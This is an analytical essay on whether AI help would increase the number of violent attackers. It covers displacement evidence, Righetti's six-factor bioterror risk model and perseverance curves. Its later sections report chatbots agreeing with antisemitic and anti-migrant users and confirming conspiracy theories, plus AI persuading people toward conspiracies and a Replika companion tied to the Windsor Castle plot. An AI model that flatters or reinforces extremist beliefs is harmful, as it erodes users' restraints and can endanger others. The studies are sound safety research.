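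The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns against taking the percentages as exact, because many of the studies were too weakly designed to support confident conclusions. Guerette notes that studies can also miss displacement, since offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to a crime that victims seldom report. Nearly half the checks looked for movement to nearby places, where police have data, while only 49 looked for a change of method. The review therefore has the least evidence on the kind of displacement that matters most for violent attacks, where someone who can't obtain or use a particular weapon may switch to another method.

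### Are ideological attackers different?

Findings about ordinary crime and suicide may overstate how much means and opportunity matter for terrorism. A shoplifter can do without the goods, but someone who thinks that God or history demands an attack may be willing to wait years and try one method after another.

Guerette's account of displacement partly supports this objection. He expects highly motivated offenders to look for new opportunities and learn new skills when prevention blocks their usual ones, while opportunists are more likely to stop. But he expects people who act from emotion to be less likely to switch once their situation changes, and many lone attackers are angry or desperate as well as ideological. Even the most determined offender needs time to learn an unfamiliar method, and fewer crimes occur in the meantime.

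Newman and Clarke reply to the objection with data on aircraft hijackings. In 1971 and 1972, hijackings averaged 27 a year in the United States and 33 elsewhere. Airports then began to screen passengers and baggage, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers. From 1973 to 1985, the averages fell to 9.4 in the United States and 22.7 elsewhere. Bombings of aircraft also fell, from 4.5 a year worldwide to 2.3, so hijackers had apparently not switched to bombing.

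This evidence is weaker than Newman and Clarke suggest. Screening and the agreement with Cuba arrived at about the same time, so the figures can't separate the effect of lost opportunity from that of a greater fear of punishment. Hijackings outside the United States had fallen from 58 a year in 1969 and 1970 before the American measures began, and they doubled between the late 1980s and the 1990s. Many of the early hijackers also wanted to get to Cuba, so they are poor stand-ins for people who want to kill. Counts of hijackings and aircraft bombings also leave out every other kind of attack. In 1993, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler looked at a wider range of incidents and found that metal detectors had reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased.

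Some attackers have also clearly changed their methods. A truck bomb failed to destroy the World Trade Center in 1993, and in 2001 al-Qaeda attacked it again with airliners. Newman and Clarke call this adaptation and compare it to the way car thieves learned to defeat steering locks. They distinguish it from displacement because it happens over years, in a kind of arms race between offenders and defenders. Anyone counting attacks over a decade still has to include adaptation, which a twelve-month evaluation would miss.

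So the objection probably holds for organized groups with money, patience and a fixed target, and is less convincing for isolated people. It also has a consequence that the people who raise it tend to overlook. Anyone determined enough to find another way whenever a method fails would have made an attempt without an easier method. AI help might make such a person more dangerous, but it wouldn't add an attacker. Marginal attackers have to come from people who would otherwise have given up or never started. The more determined would-be attackers are, the smaller the effect of AI help on their number. (The same reasoning applies when one AI model refuses and the user turns to another: only some users will bother.)

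### Weapons experience among lone attackers

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, whose two-pyramids model separates radical opinion from radical action, think terrorism researchers have concentrated on motives and neglected the means and opportunity to act, whose importance criminologists take for granted. In *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014), they argue that the most dangerous sign in a potential lone attacker is radical opinion combined with means and opportunity. Radical opinion alone is too common to be of much use as a warning sign.

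As part of their evidence, McCauley and Moskalenko compare two kinds of attackers who mostly act alone. The first group is 83 people who attacked a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996, or came near one with a weapon, and the second is 41 school attackers from 1974 to 2000. The groups differ greatly in age and circumstances, so McCauley and Moskalenko reason that any traits they share might also apply to lone terrorists. Grievances were common in both groups (67% of the first and 81% of the second), as was experience with weapons outside military service (71% and 63%). Many had also suffered from depression or had recently lost a relationship, a job or their standing with other people. McCauley and Moskalenko read these losses as part of opportunity, because they leave a person with less to lose by turning to violence.

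The comparison has no control group. Many Americans who never attack anyone have used guns, and we can't say how much weapons experience adds to the risk without knowing how many aggrieved, depressed people have it and do nothing. Some attackers may also have taken up shooting because they had already decided to kill. Which came first matters less to an investigator, because a new gun is a warning either way. Before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed fellow soldiers at Fort Hood in 2009, he had exchanged emails with a well-known extremist preacher, and the emails did not alarm security officers. He had also recently bought a pistol and a laser sight that he had no reason to own for his job. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that this purchase might have been more revealing than any assessment of his grievances.

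Jordanian intelligence officers sent al-Balawi, a doctor, to Pakistan, and he died carrying a bomb he could not have made himself. His father said that if the officers had left him alone, "he would have stayed behind his computer forever". His wife said he had already been looking for a way to reach the battlefield, and deceived Jordanian intelligence and the CIA to get there. He needed the trip and the bomb in both accounts. If his father was right, the opportunity made him an attacker, whereas his wife's account suggests that it removed the last obstacle for a man who might have found another route.

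### Finding the constraint that binds

A constraint binds for a person if removing it, while everything else stays the same, would lead that person to act. The gas evidence is persuasive because it comes close to this definition. Total suicides fell when the means changed, even though the reasons for wanting to die stayed the same. The hijacking figures are less persuasive because the opportunity and the likely punishment changed together.

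Where no such event has occurred, researchers can look at people who already have the capability to attack. Many thousands of people around the world have advanced training in laboratory biology, and almost none have used it to hurt anyone. The best-known apparent exception is Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist who, the FBI concluded, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial. If only a lack of capability held most people back, attacks by trained biologists would be common. Nearly all biologists lack the motivation to attack, and more knowledge wouldn't change what they do.

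Biologists' good record is weaker evidence about people who do want to attack. In the invented country, ten out of 100 million adults attempt an attack each year. At that rate, we would expect 100,000 biologists to make one attempt in a century. Their record so far is therefore what we would expect even if they were no more peaceful than anyone else, and it doesn't rule out that the few people with a strong wish to attack would do so if they had the skill. Biologists have also spent years in a profession and have careers and colleagues to lose. An AI model could give a lonely, angry person some of a biologist's knowledge without giving them these reasons not to misuse it.

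Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had thousands of followers, trained scientists among its members, and wealth estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leaders pursued mass killing for years. In the early 1990s its members repeatedly tried to spread biological agents, but nobody is known to have died as a result. The nerve agent they released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was deadlier. Newman and Clarke put the toll at 12 dead and thousands injured, far below what the group had hoped for.

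Aum, then, had enough motivation and money but lacked the ability to make its weapons work. In the formula for expected attacks, this lowered *s*, the chance of success, but the group kept trying. When its biological program failed, it relied on chemicals, as the objection about determined attackers would predict. Better technical help would probably have increased the number of people Aum killed much more than the number of attacks it attempted. We can't tell from Aum's history how many other people never start because they expect to fail.

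A third kind of evidence is the point at which would-be attackers stop. Clayton Waagner, the anti-abortion extremist who later closed clinics with hoax threats, had guns and had tracked down several doctors. By his own account, he had an easy shot at them but could not bring himself to pull the trigger, even though he had both the means and the opportunity. Someone who gives up after months of failed technical work still lacks the means, and help with the work might well have kept them going. Case files of abandoned plots could show which reason for stopping is more common, though people who quit early rarely leave a file.

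The internet is the closest earlier case of a technology that made knowledge easier to get. Gill, Corner and colleagues, in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, studied 223 people convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or killed while carrying out an attack there. Learning online was more common among those who planned attacks than among those who only gave support. It was also more common among those who used homemade bombs, and less common among those who attacked without weapons. Offenders seem to have looked for information when their method required it. In earlier work on lone attackers, Gill and Corner found that those outside the United States learned online more often, and suggested that Americans had less need to because they could get guns more easily.

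Gill and Corner also concluded that the internet had changed how lone attackers learn and become radicalized without increasing their numbers. If that is right, few people were held back only by a lack of the information that websites could offer. But studies of offenders leave out people who wanted to attack and gave up, so they can't measure how many people acted because of the internet or how many more would have tried with better help. A steady number of attackers could also result from two changes that cancel out, such as easier learning and closer surveillance.

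Many people lack more than one thing, so the effect of any single change is hard to predict. For example, the 900 people in the invented country who intend an attack but don't prepare might divide as follows.

| What holds them back | People |
|---|---|
| Too little motivation, whatever else they lack | 700 |
| Capability only | 100 |
| Opportunity only | 60 |
| Both capability and opportunity | 40 |

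An AI model that supplied all the missing capability would add 100 people to the 100 who already prepare. Removing every opportunity barrier instead would add 60. Doing both would add 200, 40 more than the separate effects combined, because the people in the last row need both. If 890 of the 900 lacked motivation and the other ten lacked only capability, the same model would add ten people, however good its advice was.

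These divisions are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one. The number of new attackers depends on how many people lack only what the AI provides. They could be a tiny minority of people with violent wishes and still matter, because so few people attack now that a small group could double the total. Easing a constraint substantially raises the number of acts only if the constraint is holding back many people relative to the number who already act.

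## Risk models that include the attempt rate

Nobody knows how many would-be attackers lack only capability. Anyone estimating the danger from AI help therefore has to guess how many more people would try, or leave that question out. Clymer and colleagues leave it out by using the same number of attempts with and without AI. Murray and colleagues let the number of attacks change, but they model only cyberattacks.

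A model can also include intention and still leave AI almost no way to affect it. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and gives each step its own probability. An illustrative table rates the first step as quick, cheap and highly likely to succeed. The paper counts AI as a concern when it raises a step from "low" or "medium", so any effect on a step already rated "high" is left out. It therefore treats AI's effect on the laboratory work and the release as more important to study than its effect on intention. The "high" rating is reasonable for someone who has already decided to attack, but in the population as a whole, forming the intention is by far the least likely step.

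### Six factors

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, gives the number of attempts a place of its own. The model covers one kind of attack, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, make a virus and release it to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six factors:

**expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D**

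*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. *L* is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and *O* is the share of that group who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. *R*, the "radicalization rate", is the share who would try in a given year. *E* is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

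In the earlier formula for expected attacks, *R* covers intention, preparation and the start of an attempt, while *L*, *O* and *E* make up the chance of success. The name "radicalization rate" is a little misleading, because holding extreme opinions isn't enough to be counted. The rate includes only people who work on the weapon for at least a month, the minimum time the laboratory work takes.

The first four factors differ between three groups of people. The table gives Righetti's point estimates for today and, after the arrow, for a scenario in which AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning. AI would count as reaching that level if a randomized trial found that it enabled an extra ten in every hundred people with bachelor's degrees in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if expert judges rated the attack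 plans it helped people write as satisfactory.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

### Estimating how many people would try

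No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the rate. Righetti instead used four reference classes, which are sets of comparable cases or judgments.

One reference class for the attempt rate is past efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education is known had an undergraduate degree. Across 21 million STEM graduates over 30 years, that is about one attempt per 100 million graduates per year. A stricter count, limited to groups that might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could, found about 2.5 cases since 1970, or one per 450 million graduates per year.

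Righetti also compares attempts to cause an epidemic with other rare violence, including mass shootings, serial murder, and pilots deliberately crashing airliners. Righetti thinks such attempts are more than ten times rarer than any of these, and takes plots to kill a US president as the closest match. There have been 32 recorded plots since the Second World War, in an adult population that averaged about 175 million. That is roughly 13 billion person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year), or one plot per 400 million person-years, which is 0.0025 per million. The appendix gives this figure, but the main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, which is some thirty times too high and looks like a slip.

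The most relevant class for estimating how many believers act is people whose beliefs could justify an epidemic, for example that humanity is evil or that the world must end to be saved. Righetti estimated from the sizes of online communities that about 450,000 people in the United States hold such beliefs, then used other movements to estimate the share who act. About one in 6,300 US Muslims who approve of suicide bombing joins a foreign jihadist group each year, while there is one jihadist attack in the country for every 115,500 of them. Among British environmentalists who accept property damage or rioting, there is one criminal charge a year for every 830 people and one act of terrorism for every 4.5 million. The share who act therefore varies with what counts as acting, by a factor of 18 in the first movement and more than 5,000 in the second. The jihadist figures also depend on polls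 in which 8% approved of suicide bombing. If careless answers inflated that percentage, the share of real believers who act is higher.

This method gave a middle estimate of one attempt per 2.1 billion person-years, or 0.0005 per million. Estimates ranged from about a twentieth of that to nearly 20 times as much. Righetti regards it as an underestimate, because some attackers have no ideology.

The last class is expert judgment. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Their estimates of how many people with STEM bachelor's degrees would attempt an attack ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. Two people's answers even implied that one person in a thousand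 would try. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and he treated the survey as an upper limit.

The final rates give more weight to the other three classes than to the survey. Their 90% ranges run from 0.03 to 3 per million for the PhDs and from 0.003 to 0.3 per million for each of the other two groups, so the top of each range is 100 times the bottom. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a range this wide makes the average rate for PhDs about 2.7 times the median, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it.

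In the appendix, Righetti averaged the estimates from incidents and from beliefs and concluded that about one person in a billion would seriously try in a given year, with a range from one in five billion to one in 50 million. The main table's rate for people with STEM bachelor's degrees is 30 times that estimate, which puts it above the top of the range. Expected deaths are proportional to the attempt rate, so using the appendix's figure for that group would cut its contribution to expected deaths by a factor of 30.

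If the main rates apply to whole groups, including the many people who would fail, they imply that about 2.6 people or small teams worldwide put in a month's work toward an epidemic each year. That would be about 80 in three decades, compared with the 13 recorded cases of individuals pursuing any biological agent other than a toxin. Missing records could explain the gap. The United States has had about one publicly known ricin case every three years this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year had real intentions. Past rates have also changed over time, with jihadist attacks in the West rising from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

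### Capability and attempts in the AI scenario

The overview of the six factors lists AI's effect on the attempt rate as "n/a", with a note that one could consider the possibility that AI makes bioterrorism more salient. According to a similar note, AI might make people persevere by increasing their motivation. Yet the AI scenario doubles the attempt rate for STEM bachelors and for everyone else.

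A footnote gives a different reason for the doubling, which is that more people may be willing to try if they know that AI greatly improves their chance of success. So the doubling represents an effect of capability on attempts and doesn't assume that AI persuades anyone or gives them the idea. Righetti did not change the attempt rate for PhDs, although AI doubles their laboratory success too.

We can separate the two effects by multiplying the point estimates. For PhDs today, 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million gives about 0.006 successful releases a year. People with STEM bachelor's degrees add 0.002 and everyone else adds 0.0007, for a total of about 0.0087. If a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the risk of an epidemic is about 0.17% a year. The same calculation with the other inputs gives the rest of this table.

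| Annual risk of an epidemic | Attempt rates as today | Attempt rates raised |
|---|---|---|
| Capability as today | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| Capability with AI | 0.81% | 1.38% |

Greater capability multiplies the risk by about 4.7, and the higher attempt rates multiply it by a further 1.7. These figures come from multiplying the middle values of Righetti's inputs. The published results come from simulations that draw each factor from its whole range, and they put the risk at 0.15% today and 1.05% with AI. Some difference is expected, because multiplying middle values doesn't give the middle result of a simulation when the ranges are skewed.

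The calculation also depends on what the operational figures of 67% and 33% mean. The summary table labels them as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the detailed tables use such figures as success rates. The arithmetic above treats them as success rates because that fits Righetti's argument that PhDs would find these obstacles easier. If they are instead the share caught or stopped, today's risk stays at about 0.17%, but the risk in the full AI scenario rises to 2.4%.

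How much of the increase comes from extra attempts depends on whether we raise the attempt rates before or after AI increases capability. Raising them before adds 0.05 percentage points, while raising them after adds 0.57 points, nearly half of the total increase. Both figures are correct, and they differ because each additional attempt is more dangerous when the person making it is more capable.

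Righetti's simulations show the same interaction for people with a STEM bachelor's degree. Raising only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate, to one per million, keeps them below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

In the simulations, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people come from groups with a much lower attempt rate than the PhDs. A count of capable people therefore overstates the increase in danger if the PhDs are more likely to try, but some of the experts who reviewed the model doubted that they are.

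### How long people keep going

Starting is only part of the matter, since a project like this can take many months and most people would give up. Righetti estimates perseverance with a curve that begins with everyone who puts in at least one month. The share still working after *t* months is

**S(t) = 1/t**

About 32% continue to three months, 16% to six, 8% to twelve and 4% to twenty-four. The share who continue halves each time the duration doubles.

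On the same curve, if AI cuts a twelve-month project to six months, the share of people who last long enough rises from 8% to 16%. If AI cuts it to three months, the share rises to 32%. In general, halving the effort roughly doubles the number who finish, even if nobody becomes more determined.

The appendix has a worked example with ten people, eight of whom will work for one month and two for three. One month allows one try, with a 10% chance of success, while three months allow three tries and a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI lets them fit three tries into one month, each of the ten has a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five, even though the same number of people start.

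In the main model, perseverance affects laboratory success but does not directly affect the attempt rate. This depends on how an attempt is defined. If an attempt required three months of work instead of one, only about a third of the attempts Righetti counts would qualify, and the rate for STEM bachelor's graduates would fall from 0.03 to 0.01 per million. AI help that kept people going from the first month to the third would then raise the attempt rate.

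The curve also suggests that AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months to make much difference to most of those who start. The median answers in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave people with a STEM bachelor's degree a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. On those figures, people who last at least a year account for 63% of the successes, although they are a small minority of those who start.

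The evidence for the curve is thin. Rose Hadshar, who did much of the analysis for Righetti, used public reports to estimate how long 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 other plots by lone attackers had lasted. At least 46% of the first group lasted three months and 23% lasted a year, longer than the curve predicts. Many ended in arrest, so the plotters might otherwise have continued longer, but public reports seldom cover people who quit early. Forecasters expected people to give up sooner, with about 5% lasting a year.

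Righetti also looked at diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses as a check. Curves of this general shape fit most of the data sets well, but several sets have only two to four points, which many falling curves would fit. The steepness is also uncertain, and within the range Righetti considers plausible, halving the effort could multiply the number of people who persist by anything from 1.4 to 2.9.

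Other writers have dropped these qualifications. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, states that extremist perseverance "follows a doubling decay function", with half of would-be attackers dropping out whenever the effort doubles. Klempner then argues that moving to an openly available AI model would double the effort of an attack. No measurement supports that figure, and a curve based partly on dieters can't show how many attackers would then give up.

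### A threshold for trying

Righetti's doubling of the attempt rate is a guess, and the report suggests that future work could link laboratory success to the attempt rate in a formal model. A simple version starts from the assumption that a person tries if

**desire × perceived chance of success > cost**

Desire is how much the person values a successful attack. Cost includes the work, the danger of prison or death, and any moral reluctance, measured on the same scale. Each person's lowest acceptable chance of success is cost divided by desire. Someone who cares intensely and has little to lose might accept a 1% chance. For most people, cost is greater than desire, so they wouldn't attack even if success were certain.

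When AI raises people's perceived chance of success, the only new attackers are those whose minimum acceptable chance lies between the old value and the new one. In the invented country, 100 people prepare and ten of them attempt an attack, each with a 10% chance of success. Suppose all 100 judge their chances correctly and AI raises the chance to 20%. If two people have a minimum between 10% and 20%, attempts rise to 12. With ten such people, attempts rise to 20, and with 40 they rise to 50. The expected number of successful attacks is then 2.4, 4 or 10, although the AI gives the same technical help in all three cases.

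We can express the same idea by making the number of attempts proportional to the chance of success raised to a power *k*. If nobody is near the threshold, *k* is 0 and attempts stay the same. If *k* is 1, doubling the chance of success doubles the attempts and quadruples the successful attacks. In Righetti's scenario, the laboratory success rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees rises elevenfold and their attempts double, so *k* is about 0.3.

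If the same value of *k* applies to all three groups in the AI scenario, the annual epidemic risk is 0.8% when *k* is 0, 2.2% when it is 0.5 and 6.6% when it is 1. No data show which value is correct. The correct value could also vary along the scale, since people may cluster at particular points, such as where a project stops looking hopeless.

The number of attempts depends on the chance of success that people perceive, which may differ from the real one. An AI model that gives confident but useless advice could increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. News reports that AI can build weapons might have the same effect on people who have never asked a chatbot about it. Conversely, help that people don't expect would make existing attackers more dangerous without adding new ones.

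The threshold model doesn't account for the many attackers who don't weigh costs and benefits carefully. Righetti cites work suggesting that terrorists are often poor strategists. The model also leaves out that the desire to attack can change along with the means, as al-Balawi's case suggests.

People also choose between methods. Righetti suggests that many would-be attackers won't spend long on biological weapons because easier options exist, such as conventional explosives. If AI made a virus look feasible, some of the additional attempts would come from people who would otherwise have used a bomb. Those attempts would be new in a model of epidemics, but they wouldn't add to the total number of attackers. Expected deaths could still rise steeply, because an epidemic can kill many more people than a bomb.

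### Who the extra attackers would be

If people have some idea of their own ability, those with the best chances of success tend to reach the threshold for acting first. The people who attempt attacks only because of AI will then often be less able than those who would have tried anyway.

In a hypothetical group, ten skilled people each have a 20% chance of success and 30 unskilled people each have a 5% chance. All are equally motivated, and none will try if their chance is below 12%. Without AI, only the skilled people try, and two succeed on average. If AI doubles the chance for the skilled to 40% and triples it for the unskilled to 15%, all 40 try. The skilled then achieve four successes on average and the unskilled 4.5, for a total of 8.5.

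AI at least doubled everyone's chances of success and more than quadrupled the number of successful attacks, but the average success rate rose only from 20% to 21%. An analyst who held the number of attempts fixed would predict four successes, while one who counted 40 attempts but assumed everyone had the same 40% chance as skilled people would predict 16.

Marginal attackers may also give up more easily. Suppose two people each believe they have a 20% chance of success, and a failed experiment lowers both estimates to 10%. If one would accept a 1% chance and the other needed 15% to begin, only the second has reason to stop. A perseverance curve based on the kind of people who attack today would therefore overstate how long marginal attackers keep trying. Righetti applies the same curve to all three groups, but notes that PhDs might keep trying for longer because they expect to succeed. An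 AI model that prevents the failed experiment, or explains it convincingly, would reduce the difference between marginal attackers and those who attack today.

People who attempt an attack only because of AI won't always be less able than those who would have tried anyway. As well as raising the chance of success, AI can reduce the time and effort an attack takes, for instance by shortening a year's work to three months. That might matter most to skilled people with jobs and families, who have a lot to lose from a long secret project. Some unskilled people also overrate themselves and will already have tried without AI.

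### Why the factors don't simply multiply

Multiplying averages works only if the factors are independent within each group, and ability and willingness to try may not be. If capable people are more likely to try, multiplying averages can understate today's risk and overstate how much AI increases it. Suppose that the 1% of STEM bachelors who could make the virus are ten times as likely to try as the other 99%, and that the group's overall attempt rate is still 0.03 per million. Capable people then make about 9% of the attempts instead of 1%, so today's risk from this group is about nine times the estimate from multiplying averages. If AI raises the capable share to 11%, they make about 55% of the attempts, so the risk rises about sixfold rather than the elevenfold that multiplying averages gives.

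Skilled people could instead be less likely to attempt an attack, since they usually have better jobs and more to lose. In four comments, the model's reviewers took roughly this view of people with technical degrees, and in two they argued the opposite.

Laboratory and operational success are probably connected too. Someone determined and careful enough to make a virus is likely to be better than average at avoiding the police. Righetti therefore raised the operational success rate for people who had already passed the laboratory stage, but the size of the adjustment isn't clear. For novices, the text describes an increase from about 20% to 50%, while the detailed table has 26% and the summary table 33%. Using 50% for the two less-trained groups raises the calculated risk in the full AI scenario from 1.4% to 2.0%.

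Consequences can also depend on the earlier choices. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* points out that a more dangerous strain may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and may provoke a stronger public health response, which limits the harm. It concludes that the data needed to quantify the steps don't exist and that analysts have to rely on expert judgment.

### What experts and forecasters expected

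Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model in March and April 2025. They were each asked to spend about five hours on it. They estimated every factor, saw the overall result those estimates produced, and could then give a different final answer. This last step was meant to guard against the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people who multiply many probabilities get a result that is too low because they forget that passing one stage makes passing the next more likely.

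One reviewer said that operational and laboratory success were too intertwined to separate, and another said they lost track of what they thought while working through the stages.

| Annual risk of a lone-attacker epidemic | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's simulation | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| All eleven reviewers (median) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Six specialists (median) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues' survey (median) | 0.3% | about 2% |

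The medians are close, but this is less reassuring because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which probably moved their answers closer to Righetti's. Respondents to the larger survey, who had seen neither, gave higher estimates. Righetti suggests one reason is that their question may have covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The reviewers also disagreed so much that in several cases one person's 90% range didn't overlap with another's.

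The median superforecaster gave a higher attempt rate than Righetti for every group. For people with STEM bachelor's degrees, the range was 0.01 to 1 per million, roughly three times Righetti's. Reviewers gave reasons for both lower and higher rates. One thought the experience of COVID-19 would put people off biological weapons, and another thought cuts to American science funding might be radicalizing scientists.

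They also disagreed about whether AI would lead more people to try. One expected attempts to rise in every group, most of all among STEM bachelors. Another considered raising the attempt rate but left it alone because a change seemed "too speculative", and two others made similar comments. But keeping the rate fixed is also a guess about behavior. It sets *k* at zero, which means that no additional people would try even if the chance of success rose elevenfold.

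## Whether conversations with AI create or strengthen the intention

In Righetti's AI scenario, more people attempt an attack because they expect a better chance of success. Conversations with an AI model could also increase someone's desire to attack or weaken their moral reluctance. Researchers can't test this directly, because no ethics board would approve an experiment in which a chatbot encourages volunteers to commit murder. They rely instead on experiments with ordinary opinions and actions that take little effort, on the replies chatbots give, and on a few criminal cases.

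A conversation with an AI model might help turn a grievance or belief into an intention in four ways. The model might persuade someone of an extreme idea, or strengthen one they already hold by agreeing with it. It might replace friends and relatives who would have objected. It might also lead the person to think of violence as an option.

### Persuasion toward an extreme belief

To show that AI persuades people of extreme ideas, researchers would have to randomly assign people to conversations and find that more of them approved of violence afterwards and still did months later. The closest experiments concern conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against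 the theory.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects, so its safeguards made little difference. An instruction to use only accurate claims reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the fall was still 11.0. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy.

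A second conversation correcting the false claims was enough to undo the new beliefs, and it left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. They had all begun undecided, though, and believing in a conspiracy is not the same as approving of violence.

AI can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence chosen for each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found that such conversations also reduced belief in ideas much closer to violent extremism.

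AI now persuades people about ordinary politics better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policy. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. When the experimenters limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much information AI can put into a conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

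Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Someone persuaded in a single conversation would therefore probably lose much of the new opinion during the months it takes to prepare a complicated attack. Someone who returns to the same chatbot every evening might not, but experiments built around one conversation don't test this.

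### Agreement that hardens a belief

AI models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. An experiment could test whether sycophancy hardens extreme beliefs by assigning people who already hold such beliefs to talk for several weeks with a model that either agrees with them or challenges them, then comparing how certain and how willing to act each group became. A simpler step is to measure how often chatbots agree with extremist statements.

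*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) is a study of ten AI systems for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Two analysts posed as users and raised antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant ideas. For each topic, they played someone curious about the ideas, someone already convinced, and someone who wanted to act. They held 180 conversations of ten prompts each, which produced about 1,800 replies. The analysts scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), and the table counts scores of 4 or 5 as high-risk.

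| System | Type | Average score | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA via Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
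| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, from the far-right platform Gab, produced three times as many high-risk replies as the other nine systems combined. About one in 30 replies from those nine was high-risk. Plain agreement was much more common, at 49% of Nomi's replies, 43% of Replika's and 24% of Gemini's. More than half of all high-risk replies introduced or confirmed a conspiracy theory.

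Dukić and colleagues conclude that companion apps, which companies design for friendship or romance, carry more risk than general chatbots. The companion apps averaged a score of 2.0, against 1.5 for the general systems. But there were only three companion apps, and one of them, Character.ai, scored better than Gemini. The analysts had also set up the companion characters to be "judgement-free", "edgy" and loyal, which may have made them more agreeable than a typical user's companion.

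The average score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. The safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, but the analysts also pressed harder whenever a system began to agree with them, which may explain some of the rise. The average score was nearly the same for users who wanted to act (1.7) as for those who were just curious (1.8).

The study shows that an extremist can easily find a chatbot that agrees. Analysts played the users, so the study can't show whether agreement makes a real believer more certain or more willing to use violence. People who choose Gab's chatbot may also differ from everyone else before they start using it.

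### Companionship and the Windsor Castle case

A companion app could remove a restraint on violence without promoting any extreme idea, if a lonely person confided in it and stopped talking to people who might object to an attack. Researchers could look for evidence of this by following new users and similar people without the app for several months and recording whom they talked to about their troubles. In a criminal case, we would want to know whether the attacker withdrew from other people before or after starting to use the chatbot.

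On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks he had been exchanging long messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on Replika. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one under the Treason Act, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) described this as still the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalize themselves toward violence, although a French case then before the courts looked similar.

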